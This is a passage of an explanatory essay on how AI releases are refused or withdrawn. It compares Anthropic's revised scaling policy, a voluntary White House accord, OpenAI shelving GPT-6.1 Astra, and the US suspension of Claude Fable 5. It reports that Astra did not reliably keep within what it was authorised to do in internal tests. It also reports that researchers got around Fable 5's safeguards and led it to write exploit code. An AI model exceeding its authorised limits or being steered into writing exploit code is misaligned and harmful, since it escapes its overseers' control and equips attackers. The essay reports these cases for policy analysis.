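A company that writes its own rules can change what those rules measure. In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defined the threshold as either models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons plausibly linked to automation. The new definition may well be clearer,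 but a drug company that changed the main endpoint halfway through a trial would at least have to defend the change to the FDA.

President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so an auditor who finds a serious fault cannot use it to make the company stop.

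Companies sometimes stop a release without a legal order. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up sales by holding the model back, but it ran the tests, judged the results and can change its mind, so the case is closer to a drug company abandoning a product than to a regulator rejecting one.

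### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

The clearest case of withdrawal after launch is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that a government letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody.

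A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same weaknesses and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to reduce what attackers could do.

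S&P Global (2026) reports, however, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other departments had not reviewed it, because this kind of letter did not require their review. Members of Congress complained that the government was using private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

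Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

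The table sets the four cases side by side.

| Case | Refusal or withdrawal? | Who decided | Can the developer undo it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised policy | Neither, though it allows the company to do both | Anthropic | Yes |
| White House accord | Neither | The companies that signed | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Refusal before public use | OpenAI | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Withdrawal after launch | Commerce Department | No |

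The Fable 5 case shows that a government can withdraw an AI model within hours, far faster than the FDA withdrew Makena. But the process had few other merits. The government had not said beforehand what kind of failure would lead to suspension, or what Anthropic would have to show to end it. Anthropic, which supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, objected that the process was neither transparent nor fair. The company had an obvious interest in objecting, but the letter's lack of detail supports its complaint.

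The episode also gave the government some power to refuse. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, but said this should not become the norm. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they skip the voluntary review before release. A voluntary review backed by that threat is somewhat closer to approval regulation, but it still has no published standard that a model must meet.

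Even the more ambitious *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for the largest AI projects, puts both main approvals before release, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, with monitoring afterwards.

If the building firm's agent had run on Fable 5, it would have stopped that Friday evening, whether it was drafting payments or managing the whole account. Anthropic's other models were still available, so the developer could have switched the agent to the older Opus 4.8 over the weekend. But unless the developer had already tested the agent with that model, the bookkeeper should have gone back to approving every payment starting Monday.
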